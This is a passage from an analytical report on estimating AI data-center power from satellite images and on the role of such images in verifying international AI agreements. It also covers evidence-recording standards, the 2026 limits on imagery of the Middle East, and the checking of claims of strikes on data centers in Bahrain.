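The real disagreement is therefore about power, and it arises partly because the two sides use the word differently. Heim and Pilz meant consumption, which can't be determined by counting chillers. Krawec and Epoch AI are defending estimates of capacity. Whether those estimates are accurate enough to be useful is still in dispute.

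According to Krawec, Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, and the published expected capacity was 300 MW. The published figure falls inside the range, but the range is so wide that the match is only weak evidence of accuracy. An estimate like this can distinguish Colossus from a 30 MW data center or a 1-gigawatt campus, but it couldn't show whether the owner had quietly added another 100 MW.

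Nobody in this exchange claims to see chips from orbit or to identify their users from images. Epoch AI infers the chip numbers it publishes. Nothing in Krawec's summary suggests that Heim and Pilz doubt that images can show a building.

Krawec and Epoch AI differ somewhat over whether images can show that a site is running. Krawec considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to monitoring a data center after construction, when parked cars may be almost the only visible sign of activity. Epoch AI is willing to treat the fringes around moving fans as evidence that a site is running.

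Both sides are largely right about their own uses for the images. Someone tracking the spread of computing power needs to know how many chips each country or company has, and a picture of a building is a poor substitute for that count. Checking whether a developer has finished a steel frame requires no information about the chips.

### Satellites in proposals for AI agreements

The same question comes up in research on how governments could check each other's compliance with an international agreement on AI. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that six include satellite surveillance and seven include on-site inspectors. Those six differ greatly in how much they rely on satellites.

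Wasil, Reed and colleagues give the most favorable assessment in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). They list remote sensing first among ten methods and class it as a "national technical means," which a country can use without another country's permission. They consider infrared images particularly promising because a large number of chips gives off heat that is hard to mask. But they also list ways to evade detection, including building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water. They expect any single method to miss things and recommend combining several.

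Baker and colleagues are more skeptical. They describe six main layers of verification, which use security features in the chips, devices that monitor the chips from outside, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They list satellite and aerial images among 15 supplementary methods, which they consider either very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade even when inspectors use them well. This fits the position one of them, Heim, took with Pilz in 2024.

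The two groups agree on most of the facts about satellites but use different standards for including a method. Wasil and colleagues include a method if it could help detect a violation, even if there is a known way to evade it. For their main layers, Baker and colleagues accept only methods for which they can outline a plausible defense against every evasion they have identified. Satellites do not meet this standard because a country can put a data center underground or underwater. Satellites may still help indirectly, because few companies know how to build a data center underwater, and a government that hired one to avoid satellites would create more potential whistleblowers.

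*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking AI chips and their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers." Scher and Thiergart argue that hidden data centers may be hard to find, that few companies make advanced chips, and that improvements in distributed training will let many separate sites work as one. They would still monitor data centers, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable.

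*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) is a draft agreement that gives satellites a supporting role. Satellites would check facilities that countries had declared and help identify others that might contain chips. Inspectors would then go inside to confirm whether the chips were there and count them. The draft describes the electrical equipment of a very large data center as easy to see from orbit and compares its power needs to those of aluminum smelters and desalination plants. Inspections are necessary because power lines of that size could be serving a smelter instead.

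### What a satellite finding could trigger

Under an agreement, satellite images are most useful when analysts can compare them with official statements. Scher and Thiergart suggest a registry of data centers, with 1 MW, or about 1,000 H100 chips, as a possible threshold. Analysts could then look for large sites missing from the registry, or for registered sites with much more equipment than their owners reported.

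Suppose a country has declared that a building is a warehouse, and a new image shows 40 chillers, two rows of generators and a substation beside it. The inspectors could first check permits and electricity records for an innocent explanation. If they found none, they could ask the government what the building is for. If the analyst has made a mistake, a question would do little harm, whereas a public accusation could damage the agreement.

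The government might reply that the building is a bitcoin mine. Baker and colleagues point out that mining is unusual because anyone can verify its results quickly and with near certainty. The owner could therefore prove that it had mined a certain number of coins. This wouldn't prove that the mining had happened in that building, so the inspectors might still ask to go in, where they could see what kind of machines the racks held.

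If the agreement allowed inspections of suspect sites, as six of the eight proposals do, inspectors could determine whether AI chips were present, count them, check for hidden rooms and leave cameras behind. If the government refused a visit, Baker and colleagues suggest that the other parties could presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The satellite image would be grounds for requesting the inspection, but the evidence of a violation would come from the inspection or the refusal.

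### When a search finds nothing

The value of an unsuccessful search depends on how likely it was to find a violation if one existed. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20 percent chance that a country has a secret data center. If their search would find such a site 90 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If the search would find it only 30 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 15 percent.

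Sites well below 10,000 H100e are very unlikely to be detected, because their cooling equipment looks ordinary. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility with 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter shipping container and has no noticeable cooling outside.

Whether this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Scher's draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, while two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷. The table assumes that the chips achieve 40 percent of their maximum 8-bit speed.

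| Computing capacity | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 H100e | About 5 months | About 400 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 1.5 days | About 4 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 3.5 hours | About 5 months |

Under the stricter limit, someone could break the agreement in less than half a year with the chips in one shipping container. The draft would therefore require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which is far too few to find from orbit. Satellites are much better suited to enforcing the looser limit, because breaking it at a single site would take either a very large building or several years.

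Distributed training weakens that advantage. Scher and Thiergart worry that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips in total. If the chips were H100s, each site would draw about 5 MW, half the power draw at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable.

Deliberate concealment makes the search harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100e, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. They also estimate that investigators could use chip records to trace all but around a million of the 4.5 million leading AI chips that had no identified owner. If each were equivalent to an H100, those million chips would provide about as much computing as the whole Abilene site. Chip records alone therefore can't rule out a very large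 secret data center, though satellites would probably find one if its owner hadn't concealed it. Neither method would reliably find the same chips spread over dozens of small buildings.

A country could also hide chips at sites it had declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how the owner could put extra chips in an ordinary server room, in an area that supposedly had none or in a secret room, or could move them during an inspection. The suggested checks include counting chips, searching items that leave the building and recording video on site. Satellites would be little help, because a declared data center is supposed to have chillers and generators.

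### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Wasil and colleagues report that it routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what governments have told it and to plan inspections. The agency's analysts start with a country's description of its facilities, so they can have reason to ask about even a small unexplained building.

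The IAEA sends inspectors to facilities during construction to check that the design matches what the government declared and that there are no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar practice for data centers. An analyst who sees the steel frame going up in satellite images could tell inspectors when to visit, before the builders close the walls.

Analysts outside the IAEA also use satellite images of nuclear sites. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, which found signs of tunneling and drilling at China's Lop Nur test site and interpreted them as maintenance and possible expansion. As with a data center, the images could show that people were preparing the site, but analysts had to infer its future use.

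The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker inside the building. Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and dust from a facility can contain traces of material that is no longer there. Chips leave no comparable trace when they are removed. A chip also looks the same whether it is running a permitted calculation or a forbidden one, so inspectors who have counted every chip still need another way to check what the chips are doing.

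Location matters less for computing than for nuclear material. A country must have nuclear material to use it, but a company can rent chips on another continent and send its work there over the internet. A satellite image of the data center would show the building, but not that a company in another country was using its chips.

AI may be easier to control through its chip supply. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processor chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used in their production. If inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would need to search for hidden data centers only once, when the agreement began. Satellites could help most with that search, because it would have to find chips that companies had installed before tracking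 began.

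## Recording the work so that others can check it

The company or government behind a data center may dispute an analyst's conclusions from pictures of it. A good record lets a stranger check those conclusions by obtaining the same pictures, finding the same machines and repeating the arithmetic. The analyst has to write the record while working, because few people can remember months later why they rejected another campus in the same county.

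### What to write down

The record for each image needs the provider, scene identifier, capture time, resolution and viewing angle. The scene identifier, which is the image's number in the provider's catalog, matters most because a provider may photograph a site several times in a week. Sentinel-2 file names include the satellite, capture time and map square, so anyone who has the name can download the same image for free. Google Earth doesn't display a scene identifier, so the best substitute is a screenshot, along with the date shown over each building and the date the analyst looked.

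The capture time should be in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference clock, because the same moment can have different dates in different places. When the American satellite company Planet Labs withheld images of the Middle East in 2026, CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) gave the cutoff as March 8, local time, while The Jerusalem Post gave it as March 9. To find out whether an image from that night was available, a reader would need to know which time zone each report used. An exact time also lets others calculate the sun's elevation and check any shadow measurement.

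Some sellers use software to make the pixels smaller than those the satellite recorded, so the record should give both the original resolution and the resolution as sold. It should also give the viewing angle's direction and its degrees from vertical, because a wall can hide the generators behind it in an image taken at an angle.

The analyst should keep the original file untouched and mark up a copy. A hash, a short code that software computes from a file, lets others confirm they have the same file, because even a small change produces a different code. The hash can't show that the file was genuine in the first place.

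For the location, the analyst records the coordinates and the object they mark. If the work began with a photograph from the ground, the record should list each feature in it beside the matching feature in the satellite image. It should also list the candidate sites the analyst rejected and the reasons. Without that list, a reader can't tell whether the analyst also compared the photograph with the company's other campuses.

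Each date needs two scene identifiers, one for the last image without the feature and one for the first image with it. The analyst should list the images in between that were too cloudy or too coarse to help, so nobody suspects that a useful one was left out. The record also has to define the event being dated, to avoid disagreements like the one over when clearing began at Vineland.

To record an equipment count, the analyst numbers every machine on an annotated image. A second analyst then counts from an unmarked copy without knowing the first result. If one finds 40 chillers and the other finds 38, they can use the numbered image to find the two they disagree on. Both original counts should stay in the record after the analysts agree. The second analyst should also identify the type of machine independently, to catch errors like the one at Fairwater. Two people with the same training may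 still make the same mistake, so a permit that names the equipment is a better check on its type.

An estimate needs to come with its formulas, the value and source of every constant, a version number and a list of corrections. Otherwise, readers may mistake a change in the method for a change at the site, as they could with Epoch AI's two figures for Prometheus.

### A record for an invented site

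The table gives a short record for one hall on an invented campus in Nebraska. The analysts began with an undated photograph of the hall.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Image A | Provider X, scene PX-0304-0087; March 4, 2026, 17:12 UTC; 30 cm; 14° from vertical, seen from the west |
| Image B | Sentinel-2, file name saved; May 10, 2026, 17:29 UTC; 10 m; close to vertical |
| Image C | Provider X, scene PX-0619-0132; June 19, 2026, 17:05 UTC; 30 cm; 22° from vertical, seen from the west |
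| Location | 40.1234° N, 99.8765° W, marking the southeast corner of Hall 2 |
| Paired features | Water tower in line with the hall's northeast corner; bend in the public road to the right of the substation |
| Rejected candidates | North campus: no water tower. East campus: generator rows run north to south, but those in the photograph run east to west |
| Date of chillers | Absent in A, present in C: a bracket of 107 days. B is too coarse to narrow it |
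| Count | Air-cooled chillers; first analyst 40, second analyst 38. The other two are in the hall's shadow. Both accepted 40 after brightening the image |
| Constants | 1.65 MW of cooling per chiller, from a data sheet for a similar model; cooling overhead 1.1 and peak PUE 1.4, both assumed |
| Estimate | 40 × 1.65 = 66 MW of cooling; 66 ÷ 1.1 = 60 MW of IT power; 60 × 1.4 = 84 MW of facility power |
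| Range | 43 to 84 MW of IT power, using a factor of 1.4 |
| Version | 1.1, July 2, 2026. Version 1.0 wrongly treated the owner as a hyperscaler, used a peak PUE of 1.2 and gave 72 MW of facility power |
| Files | Originals of A, B and C, with hashes, in the first analyst's archive |

A critic can now see where the work is weak. The second analyst's original count would have given 57 MW of IT power instead of 60, a small difference compared with the range of 43 to 84 MW. Using the data sheet for "a similar model" is a bigger weakness, because nobody has identified the actual chiller. The date bracket is also wide, but anyone who finds a sharp image from late April could halve it.

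### Standards for evidence

The best-known guide to this kind of record is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), which the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the University of California, Berkeley School of Law. It covers the use of public digital material to investigate war crimes and human rights violations. Andrea Fortuna's *Berkeley Protocol* (2025) lists the guide's six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis.

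The phases separate collecting an item from deciding what it shows. An analyst who finds a worker's photograph of a data center should save the post and the picture before trying to locate the site from landmarks such as water towers, because the worker may delete the post the same day. Satellite images are less likely to be lost, because the provider normally keeps a copy. The scene identifier is therefore especially valuable, since others can use it to find the same image as long as the catalog stays open.

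According to OHCHR, lawyers must typically establish the authenticity and chain of custody of such material before a court will admit it. The chain of custody records who has held an item and what they did with it. OHCHR also warns that unsound collection or preservation makes material unreliable for establishing facts. AFCEA's *The Berkeley Protocol* includes another of the guide's principles, identifying the type of investigation and its end goal. An investor tracking a late building probably doesn't need a full custody log. An analyst whose work might lead to an inspection under a treaty should keep one from the first day.

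Bellingcat and the Global Legal Action Network, a nonprofit group of lawyers, have published a method for investigations that may end up in court. It emphasizes preserving online material and documenting how investigators reached each conclusion. Bellingcat's head of research, Carlos Gonzalez, says in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that without near-real-time images, findings need more careful qualification until investigators can confirm them visually. For a data center, that could mean writing "the roof was complete by June 19" instead of "the roof was complete in May."

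According to The Engine Room's *RESOURCES FOR HUMAN RIGHTS DOCUMENTERS*, the International Criminal Court's technical protocol for digital evidence requires metadata that includes the chain of custody in chronological order, the identity of the source, and information about the original author and recipient. An analyst's record of an image should therefore name both the satellite company and the person who downloaded or bought the image.

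In 2016, the International Criminal Court convicted Ahmad Al Faqi Al Mahdi of directing attacks on religious and historic buildings in Timbuktu, Mali. Prosecutors used satellite images together with photographs and videos of the destruction. The satellite images showed which buildings were gone, and the videos added evidence of people destroying them. But Al Mahdi pleaded guilty, so the case wasn't a hard test of the images.

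The former Bosnian Serb general Zdravko Tolimir contested aerial images at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The United States had given prosecutors pictures of suspected mass graves near Srebrenica on the condition that they not discuss how it had collected or analyzed them. Tolimir objected that this left the pictures' authenticity in doubt. In their 2012 judgment, the judges accepted the pictures, partly because investigators had used them to find graves. For a data center, a permit or an inspection could likewise make up for missing information about an image's source, but an analyst can't count on getting either.

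### How much of Epoch AI's work a stranger can repeat

Epoch AI publishes far more than a commercial tracker does, so it is worth checking against the same list.

| Part of the record | What Epoch AI provides | What a stranger can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Dated, annotated pictures | Large changes, using free Sentinel-2 images |
| Location | Documented sites | Finding the campus and measuring its area |
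| Dates | A timeline with reasons for many entries | Brackets for land clearing and large roofs; moving fans need the sharp pictures |
| Equipment | Descriptions and labeled examples | A recount, if the published picture is sharp enough |
| Estimates | Formulas, constants, an error sheet and a data file | Most of the arithmetic after the cooling model |

The arithmetic is the easiest part to repeat. Epoch AI lists Google's Omaha site at 3.93 × 10²⁰ operations per second, 237 MW of IT power and a capital cost of $9.0 billion. Dividing the site's operations per second by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵ gives about 199,000 H100e, the published number. Multiplying 0.237 gigawatts by $38 billion per gigawatt gives the published cost. These checks can catch a typing error, but they can't show whether the 237 MW is right or whether Google installed the chips that Epoch AI assumes.

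Epoch AI's comparison of data-center sizes is more fully repeatable. Epoch AI used documented locations and measured the land area of three campuses in Copernicus Browser, a free website for viewing Sentinel-2 images. It also gives page numbers for the photographs and blueprints that informed the measurements, such as page 157 of a document about Abilene, so a reader who doubts an area can open the same page and redraw the outline.

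The cooling estimates are harder to repeat. Epoch AI explains which features its model uses and links to a spreadsheet of errors, but anyone rebuilding the model would also need the fitted equations and the product specifications behind them. The image credits in the methodology list suppliers such as Airbus and Vexcel, sometimes with a year, but give no scene identifiers, so anyone who wanted to buy the same image would have to search a catalog for it.

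A caption that numbered Omaha's cooling towers and named the building each one serves would also have prevented the confusion over the permit.

Krawec points out in a report for the Federation of American Scientists that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images. This is a gap because two people can apply the same formula correctly and still get different results if they disagree about what the machines are. Epoch AI says its team vets every data point, which is useful, but publishing a second analyst's count would let outsiders see how often trained analysts disagree.

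Epoch AI discloses some of its mistakes, including the one at Fairwater, and its website has a form for reporting others. The suggested citation in Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025) includes the date of access, which is important because the database changes every few weeks. But readers can't recover an old figure from the date alone, so anyone who relies on the database should save the downloadable file on the day they use it.

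### Prices and licenses

Even a perfect record is little use to someone who can't get the images. CJR reports that Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single sharp picture. At $300 each, the two pictures that bracket a date would cost $600. If all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database had five sharp pictures, as Omaha does, buying them again would cost almost $150,000. A critic with a small budget will have to choose a few claims to check.

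A commercial image license normally doesn't let the buyer redistribute the original file, though it often allows them to publish an annotated version. Terms vary, so an analyst who expects others to check the work should ask about publication rights before buying an image.

More than one organization can have rights in a published image. When its database opened, Epoch AI (2025) said it was releasing everything for free, including satellite images it had commissioned. Its data has a Creative Commons license, which allows anyone to reuse it with credit. But some pictures in its methodology carry an Airbus copyright notice, and Epoch AI can pass on only the rights that Airbus has granted. A reader who wants to reprint one should check with both companies. GIJN gives similar advice about its own website, where articles are generally free to republish but images usually have different licenses.

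If the license bars sharing the image file, the analyst can usually still publish the scene identifier, the counts and each machine's coordinates. Another customer can then buy the same scene and check each point. The analyst can also have someone review the image privately if the license allows it, but readers then have to trust the reviewer.

Free Sentinel-2 images avoid most of these problems, so they are worth citing even when a sharper image is available. If the sharper image shows chillers beside a new hall, anyone can use a Sentinel-2 image from the same week to confirm at least that the hall was there.

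### The Middle East restrictions of 2026

Sometimes nobody can buy the image. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran struck back at American bases and other targets in the Gulf. Within days, Planet Labs began to limit access to its pictures of the region.

| Date in 2026 | Planet Labs' policy |
|---|---|
| March 6 | Four-day delay for new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones, but not Iran |
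| March 9 to 11 | Delay extended to 14 days and to all of Iran |
| April 4 | Images withheld indefinitely, back to March 9 |
| By early July | Restrictions on the archive rolled back |
| November | Access only partly restored |

The second row gives a range because CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* dates the notice to customers to March 9 and CJR dates it to March 11. Planet said it imposed the early delays to keep adversaries from using its pictures to endanger allied personnel and civilians (Al-Monitor, 2026). The April decision followed a US government request to all satellite-image providers (Shakil, 2026). Planet said it would still release some pictures case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

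The request was voluntary. American licenses for imaging satellites let the government order a company to withhold pictures for national security, a power called shutter control. CJR reports that the government has never formally used it. Under a 2020 update to the rules, such an order must cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary. A voluntary hold can be broader, and it is hard for a company to refuse a request from its largest customer.

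Vantor, another large American provider, said it was following its own policies. According to CBS News, Vantor's controls can limit who can order new images or buy old ones. A customer could therefore publish a finding based on a Vantor image that another analyst isn't allowed to buy, even with the correct scene identifier.

It is unclear how much of Planet's imagery is still restricted. SatNews (2026) reported on July 5 that Planet had rolled back its restrictions after nearly four months. But in November, the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs wrote in the New York Times that access had remained restricted for much of the year. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), a summary of their article from November 29, describes access to Planet's imagery as partly restored. The July change either covered only some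 of the imagery or didn't last.

More rules may follow. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). An analyst studying a site in the Middle East should ask each provider what it will sell now, because its policy may have changed since an earlier purchase.

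For data-center work, the hold mattered because it covered the Gulf states, where Krawec's Ajman site is. If builders had finished a roof between March 9 and July 5, an analyst who used only Planet's pictures would have had a date bracket of about 118 days. Sentinel-2 could have narrowed the bracket for the roof, but not for the small fans beside it.

When a provider withholds images, the gap in the record may be temporary. SatNews reports that Planet's satellites kept taking pictures while software hid them from customers. If a company later releases its archive, an analyst can use it to narrow earlier date brackets. Noting the dates on which a provider was withholding images helps others know to look again later.

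Governments can also delay the release of free images. On May 26, the United States asked the European Union to delay some Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 products by 24 hours, according to the Council of the EU. The EU agreed on July 13. Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) describes the area as the Gulf, but Malagis specifies a small part of the Gulf of Oman. A one-day delay hardly affects an analyst dating a building to within weeks.

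### Two data centers in Bahrain

In July 2026, free images provided an independent check on a claim about damaged data centers. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" the central infrastructure of an Amazon data center in Bahrain. The IRGC also released sharp satellite pictures, through the news agency Tasnim, showing heavy damage at two sites in the towns of Zallaq and Askar.

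In March, Amazon confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone had landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it, as Fortune (2026) reported. In July, it declined to comment. Its public status page already listed the Bahrain region as unavailable, as Tom's Hardware notes, so a new strike there would not have shown up as a new outage.

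Bloomberg checked the Iranian claim against Sentinel-2 images. According to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, the images showed evidence of damage at both sites. Adam Farrar, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said the apparent timing and locations of the damage were consistent with the Iranian pictures, but that the Sentinel-2 images did not show the extent of the damage.

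In an image with 10-meter pixels, a burned patch of roof 40 meters by 30 meters fills 12 pixels and should be visible if its color has changed enough. A hole 3 meters across fills about 7 percent of one pixel. But the servers under the small hole might all be ruined, while the burned roof might have kept the fire out, so neither the number of changed pixels nor their color would show how many computers still worked.

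The match with Sentinel-2 makes it very unlikely that Iran invented the damage altogether, but it doesn't confirm every crater in the sharper Iranian pictures or the claim that the site was destroyed. Someone could add a few broken walls or destroyed chillers to a genuine picture, and Sentinel-2 might show no difference.

The dates need similar care. ICT Business reports that the conflict monitor Armed Conflict Location and Event Data recorded strikes at Askar on July 18 and 21 and at Zallaq on July 24. Sentinel-2 normally passes every five days, so both Askar strikes could have happened between two consecutive images. An analyst could then confirm that damage appeared between those images but couldn't tell which strike caused which damage. The w.media article about the IRGC's claim appeared on July 22, so if the monitor's dates are right, the claim can't have been about the Zallaq strike.

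One Amazon site in Bahrain already had damage from March, and Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reported another strike before the July attacks. If an analyst compared a February image with one from late July, the earlier damage could look new. The best "before" image would be a clear one from just before July 18.

Images don't show who the tenant is either. ICT Business reports that Batelco, Bahrain's main telecommunications operator, runs the Askar site and that Amazon has infrastructure there. "Damage at a Batelco site that hosts Amazon equipment" is therefore more careful than "Amazon's data center destroyed," even though both could refer to the same building.

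The Washington Post had used a similar method on a larger set of Iranian pictures. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, reports that the newspaper worked out the locations of 128 pictures and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2 images. According to CJR, the reporters also laid the Iranian pictures over the latest sharp images they could get from Planet.

Analysts studying pictures released by Iran counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. In older Planet images, they found ten damaged or destroyed structures that the Iranian pictures didn't show. A party to a war chooses which pictures to release, so a count based only on those pictures can be wrong even if every picture is genuine.

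### Whether to publish coordinates

The Bahrain attacks also complicate the advice to record exact coordinates. Coordinates help a critic check an analyst's work, but in a war an attacker might use them too. Daily Sabah reports that the IRGC threatened major American technology companies in the Middle East, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple.

There are still good reasons to publish a site's location. Readers need it to check the geolocation, and the location of a large building is rarely secret. Owners often disclose it in permit applications, and neighbors can see the cranes. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from an American provider, and Iran has its own sources of satellite data. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, told Ballinger and Toombs that competitors, including Chinese companies, quickly offered pictures of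 places that American companies had stopped supplying, which would mean that withholding images hurts reporters and aid groups more than armies.

The case for withholding is strongest when the analyst has added information. A roof is easy to find, but an annotated picture may also identify the substation that supplies the building and its backup generators. Collecting those details for dozens of sites saves an attacker work, even if each one was already public. An attack could also harm the people who work in these buildings, and the analyst can't take a file back after publishing it. Iran has other sources for this information, but some armed groups may not.

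Rounding the coordinates is a poor way to hide a site. Rounding latitude to two decimal places moves a point by at most about 550 meters, and anyone looking at a free image of the area would soon find a hall hundreds of meters long. The building's outline in a published picture could also reveal the location. If the location needs protection, the analyst has to withhold the coordinates, the picture, and the list of matching features.

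A delay may be better when the danger comes from fresh information. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem" and that he wasn't sure an indefinite hold did. He was talking about images of a war zone, where troops and vehicles move. The argument is weaker for data centers, because a substation will still be in the same place two weeks later.

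For a site in Texas with public permits, the value of letting others check the work will normally outweigh the small risk added by publishing the full record. If attackers have already struck data centers in the site's country, the analyst can reasonably publish the town, the dates and the total count, and share exact coordinates and equipment maps only with reviewers who agree to protect them. The analyst should then state in the public record that these details were withheld, and name the reviewers if they consent. The analyst can also publish a hash of the full record, so that if the record is released after the conflict, anyone can confirm it is the version the reviewers saw.
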